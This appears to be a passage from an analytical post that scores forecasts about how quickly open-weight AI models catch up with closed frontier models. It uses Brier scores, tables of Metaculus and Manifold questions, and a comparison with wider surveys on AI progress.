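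C is 1 by design, so the answer is S. An answer of 1 would mean the secrets add nothing, and an answer of 10 would put them at the bottom of the range Aschenbrenner gave for well-protected secrets. The question must name a particular model because the value of a method can change with scale. Respondents should give a range as well as a best guess.

The organisers could then ask the same question with distillation allowed. Suppose the median answer is 4 without distillation and 1.5 with it. On a logarithmic scale, distillation would recover about 70% of the secrets' value. A panel that answered 4 both times would believe that the secrets are valuable and that followers can't recover them from a model's outputs.

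Nobody could check these answers directly, but a forecasting platform could ask a conditional version:

> If, before 1 January 2028, a developer publishes the full recipe for a model trained with at least as much computation as [closed model] and without outputs from closed models, will that model match [closed model] on [private test]?

The platform would annul the question if no model met the condition. This is likely because few prominent developers publish a full recipe, and those with enough computing power have little reason to give up distillation. Forecasters who expect an annulment have little incentive to think hard about their answers.

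A closed developer could answer a smaller version of this question itself. It could train two modest-sized models with the same amount of compute, one using its own methods and one using only published methods. An outside evaluator could then report the difference as a compute multiplier without disclosing the methods. The developer would have to repeat the comparison at several scales, because a method may be worth much more in a frontier model than in a small one.

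## How accurate the forecasts were

Nobody appears to have posted questions on a forecasting platform about how much frontier AI depends on undisclosed techniques, so only forecasts about open models catching up can be scored. A fair comparison would use each question's probability at the same time before its deadline, such as twelve months. Only one resolved question has a surviving forecast from that early, and it comes from a market with three traders. Most of the others date from the last weeks before the deadline, when the outcome should have been easier to predict.

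Metaculus also publishes a score for the crowd's forecast on each question, and in two cases it can replace the missing history. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, this "baseline score" is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for complete certainty in the right answer. If p is the probability given to what actually happened, the score is

B = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

Metaculus averages the score over the time the question is open. Solving for p therefore gives the constant forecast that would have earned the same score. For example, 103 people forecast Metaculus' *Will a non-proprietary LLM be in the top 5 of the chat.lmsys.org* (2023), a question about the Chatbot Arena ranking on 30 September 2023. The answer was No and the crowd scored 66.2, so

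p = 2^(0.662 − 1) ≈ 0.79

The crowd scored the same as if it had forecast a constant 21% chance of Yes. Its final forecast was 1%, but by then anyone could check the leaderboard.

This method doesn't work when a question resolves early, because Metaculus scores the remaining time as zero. The crowd scored only 22.0 on Metaculus' question about whether there would be an open equivalent of GPT-4 before 2027. If the question opened when OpenAI released GPT-4 and resolved when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, that score would correspond to a forecast of about 77%. Other dates would imply different forecasts, so this question is unscored in the table.

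The table also includes two Manifold markets on much vaguer claims, *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'* and *Will open-source AI win*.

| Question | Source | Forecast of Yes | When | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open model beats o1 or o1-preview on two benchmarks by 30 September 2025 | Manifold | 76% | 12 months before the deadline | Yes | 0.06 |
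| Open model in Arena's top five on 30 September 2023 | Metaculus | 21% | average over the last 5 weeks | No | 0.04 |
| Frontier open model on 1 January 2024 | RyanBeck and colleagues | 6% | average over the last 12 weeks | No | 0.003 |
| Llama model first on Arena at the end of September 2024 | Metaculus | 18% | in the last 10 weeks | No | 0.03 |
| Chinese model in Arena's top three within 12 months | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 30% | final forecast, by 23 January 2025 | Yes | 0.49 |
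| Frontier open model on 1 January 2025 | RyanBeck and colleagues | 15% | in the last month | Yes | 0.72 |
| Frontier open model on 1 January 2026 | NMorrison | 64% | 11 weeks before | Annulled | none |
| Model as good as GPT-4 available for download before 2025 | Metaculus | not recoverable | | Yes | none |
| Open equivalent of GPT-4 before 2027 | Metaculus | not recoverable | | Yes | none |
| Meta model outperforms GPT-4 by the end of 2024 | Manifold | not recoverable | | Yes | none |
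| Open model beats GPT-4 in 2024, by general recognition | Manifold | not recoverable | | Annulled | none |
| Open models "unbeatable" by the end of 2025 | Manifold | not recoverable | | No | none |
| Open-source AI "wins" through 2025 | Manifold | not recoverable | | Settled at 7% | none |

The outcome in the first row is based on R1's published scores. "Not recoverable" means that no surviving forecast is dated before the outcome was clear.

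Ben Cottier forecast in 2022 that leading developers would become more closed and that Google would openly release fewer of its best models. These forecasts would score 0.09 and 0.12, respectively. They are not in the table because they concern what companies would release, not whether anyone would catch up.

### Against two simple rules

The six scored forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.25 anyone could get by answering 50% to every question. Without the market on o1, which had three traders, the average rises to 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. Adding the final forecasts of 99% on the two unscored Metaculus questions about GPT-4 would lower the six-forecast average to 0.17, but those forecasts reflected what was already in the news.

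The other simple rule is to assume that the last measured lag will persist. The o1 market, which allows a full comparison, was priced at 76% on 20 September 2024 and had a deadline of 30 September 2025. At that time, the last open model to catch up with a famous closed one was Llama 3.1 405B, 16 months after GPT-4. Adding 16 months to the release of o1-preview on 12 September 2024 gives 12 January 2026, after the deadline, so the rule's forecast is 0%. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the outcome was Yes.

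| Forecaster | Forecast | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold's traders | 76% | (0.76 − 1)² | 0.06 |
| Always 50% | 50% | (0.5 − 1)² | 0.25 |
| The 16-month lag persists | 0% | (0 − 1)² | 1.00 |

The traders scored much better than the rule. But the rule would have scored a perfect 0 with the other lag for Llama, the 71 days since a closed model had first reached Llama's own level. That lag gives a date of 22 November 2024, well before the deadline. Both lags were defensible, and the rule doesn't specify which one to use.

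It would also have wrongly predicted that no model as good as GPT-4 would be available for download before 2025. The previous lag, between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, was 23 months. Adding that to GPT-4's release date gives mid-February 2025, six weeks after the deadline. For the question about a frontier open model on 1 January 2025, the nearest equivalent is to repeat the previous year's answer, No. That scores 1.00, even worse than the crowd's 0.72.

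The rule does badly on these questions partly because it treats a date as certain. It is better at predicting the size of the lag. Dborin predicted parity on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, or 3.1 months, that day. Someone who had assumed in June that GLM-5.2's lag of 3.4 months would persist would have been close, although the two lags were measured on different indexes from the same firm. Dean's fairly successful six-month forecast for China relied on the same assumption.

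A Manifold market that is still open will test the rule again. Traders are forecasting how long open developers will take to match the best closed model in 2027, and the expected delay is 9.3 months. The prices imply a 28% chance of two months or less, 22% for two to six months and 50% for more than six. Most of the general lags measured in 2026 were between two and six months, so the rule would favour that range, but the prices make it the least likely of the three. Only two people had traded.

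### How few independent tests there are

Two of the six scored forecasts account for 90% of the total penalty, and their outcomes came within about three weeks of each other in January 2025. The standard error of the average is about 0.12, so the data can't show whether the crowds were better or worse than the 50% rule. The six questions are not independent, although the standard error calculation treats them as if they were.

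A few releases settled many of the questions. Llama 3.1 405B settled the market on Meta and the question about a downloadable GPT-4. R1 settled the RAND question and met the performance condition of the o1 market. It may also have settled a Polymarket contract that, according to the rules reproduced by Struct, would pay out if any open model had one of Arena's three highest scores by the end of 2025. R1 ranked third in January, so it would have qualified if the contract was already trading.

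If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of ρ, the questions are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With six questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.7. The 0.5 is only an illustration, but any substantial correlation leaves very little evidence.

Two of the questions appear more than once, and counting the duplicates would make the sample look larger than it is. The RAND question has two listings, and the one on RAND Forecasting Initiative shows the same 88 forecasters, 231 forecasts and final probability of 30% as the other. Metaculus also included the January 2025 frontier question in a separate contest, *AI Wins Coding Competition in 2024*, as a pair of conditional forecasts. Forecasters gave 20% whether or not an AI won the competition. No AI won, so Metaculus annulled one forecast and resolved the other as Yes. The resolved 20% forecast is undated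 and would score 0.64, but counting it would penalise forecasters twice for the same event.

Annulments matter a great deal in such a small sample, where one question could have determined whether the crowds beat the 50% rule. If Metaculus had resolved the 2026 frontier question as Yes instead of annulling it, the 64% forecast would have scored 0.13 and lowered the overall average to 0.21. If the answer had been No, the forecast would have scored 0.41 and raised the average to just over 0.25.

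Question writers also affect the average by choosing how hard to make the questions. The "unbeatable" market was about a 2023 claim by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. It would resolve Yes only if Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, judged open models decisively more powerful or more cost-efficient at the end of 2025. One trader saw no way it could resolve except No. An undated earlier copy of the market on Manifold showed a probability of 12%, and a later comment mentions 1%. A 1% forecast on a near-certain No scores 0.0001, and adding ten such questions would cut the table's average from 0.22 to 0.08 without requiring much skill from the forecasters.

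A threshold close to the current value makes a better test, because forecasters can't score well just by spotting an absurd claim. In July 2024, the best closed model led the best open one by 58 Elo points on Arena's coding ranking. In Manifold's *EOY 2025* market, eight traders gave a 29% chance that the lead would be under 50 points at the end of 2025. The market's result can't be recovered.

Vague wording can make a forecast impossible to score. The market on whether open-source AI would "win" depended on output, real-world use and prestige. Someone deciding how to settle it suggested 25%, starting from an estimate that open models produced 30% of output and subtracting five points for lower prestige. The market settled at 7%. Forecasts can't be scored against either percentage because neither is an observed event.

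### The record on AI in general

Researchers have far more data on forecasts of AI progress as a whole. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions out of 111 that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned from Metaculus. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto found no evidence of bias across all the questions.

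The crowd did only slightly better than chance, despite the prize money. About 70% of its forecasts were more accurate than one that spread the probability evenly over the allowed range. Accuracy did not improve with the number of forecasters, which ranged from about 25 to 100 per question, so the number of forecasters in the table above is a poor guide to how much to trust a forecast. Prieto also found no strong evidence that accuracy fell when questions closed longer before their outcomes.

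In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that domain experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading comprehension test). Its expert panel, LEAP, seemed to underestimate progress too. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

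A commenter objected that this section had only 15 problems. Four earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than the other four combined. The objection has some merit, because a model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more of the 15 about 5% of the time. If five such models took the test independently, the chance that at least one would solve five or more is about 22%.

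Luck could therefore explain part of the jump, which may not reflect five years of expected progress in a few weeks. But the panel was forecasting the best score anyone would achieve, even by luck. The question will resolve at 33% or higher, so the median forecast for 2026 was too low.

Epoch AI's review of a survey about 2025 found more accurate forecasts. AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited most of the 421 respondents through its newsletter and social media posts. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The respondents were probably more optimistic about progress than most forecasters.

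| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The respondents' forecasts were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. While the survey was still open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the software score to 71.7% and the mathematics score to 24%. Some respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores because these could bring more scrutiny. They overestimated how secretive companies would be about results, which is different from secrecy about methods.

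The same respondents did worse on yes/no questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores were 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of 0.26 was slightly worse than always answering 50% would have scored. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped the category.

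### Does underestimating AI mean underestimating open models?

The accuracy of the forecasts depends on whether the target is fixed. Suppose the best closed model scores 60 on some scale, closed models gain ten points a year, and open models are six months behind, at 55. A forecaster who expects this to continue predicts that a closed model will reach 70 in 12 months and an open one in 18.

If progress doubles to 20 points a year but open models stay six months behind, a closed model reaches 70 in six months and an open one in 12. The forecaster underestimated open models in one sense, because the forecast date for the open model was six months too late, but predicted the lag exactly. The gap in points grows from five to ten, so anyone who predicted that open models would come within six points of the frontier would have been too optimistic about them.

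General underestimation of AI should therefore cause errors mainly on questions with a fixed target, such as matching GPT-4 or o1. The scored forecasts don't fit this pattern. The only forecast with a fixed target was 76% for an event that happened. The two large errors were on questions about frontier status and a top-three place, where open or Chinese models had to keep up with competitors that were also improving. Those forecasters underestimated these models relative to their rivals or misjudged how the rules would apply, and underestimating AI as a whole would not explain either mistake.

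Forecasters also did not consistently underestimate open models relative to closed ones. The six probabilities in the table add up to 1.7, so the crowds expected between one and two Yes answers, and there were three. Even if the questions were independent, the standard deviation would be about 0.9, so chance could easily explain the difference. Dborin's prediction of parity overestimated open models.

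Assuming no change works poorly for forecasting scores but can work well for lags. On Cybench, someone who expected the score to stay at 35% would have been wrong by 47 points, compared with 20 for the median respondent. Scores rise as models improve, but the lag can stay the same for years if open and closed models improve equally fast. Epoch AI's estimates of the average lag barely changed between October 2025 and May 2026, while closed models kept setting new records. To predict the lag, a forecaster has to judge whether open developers will speed up or slow down relative to closed ones, and a good record of forecasting benchmark scores is little evidence of being able to do that.
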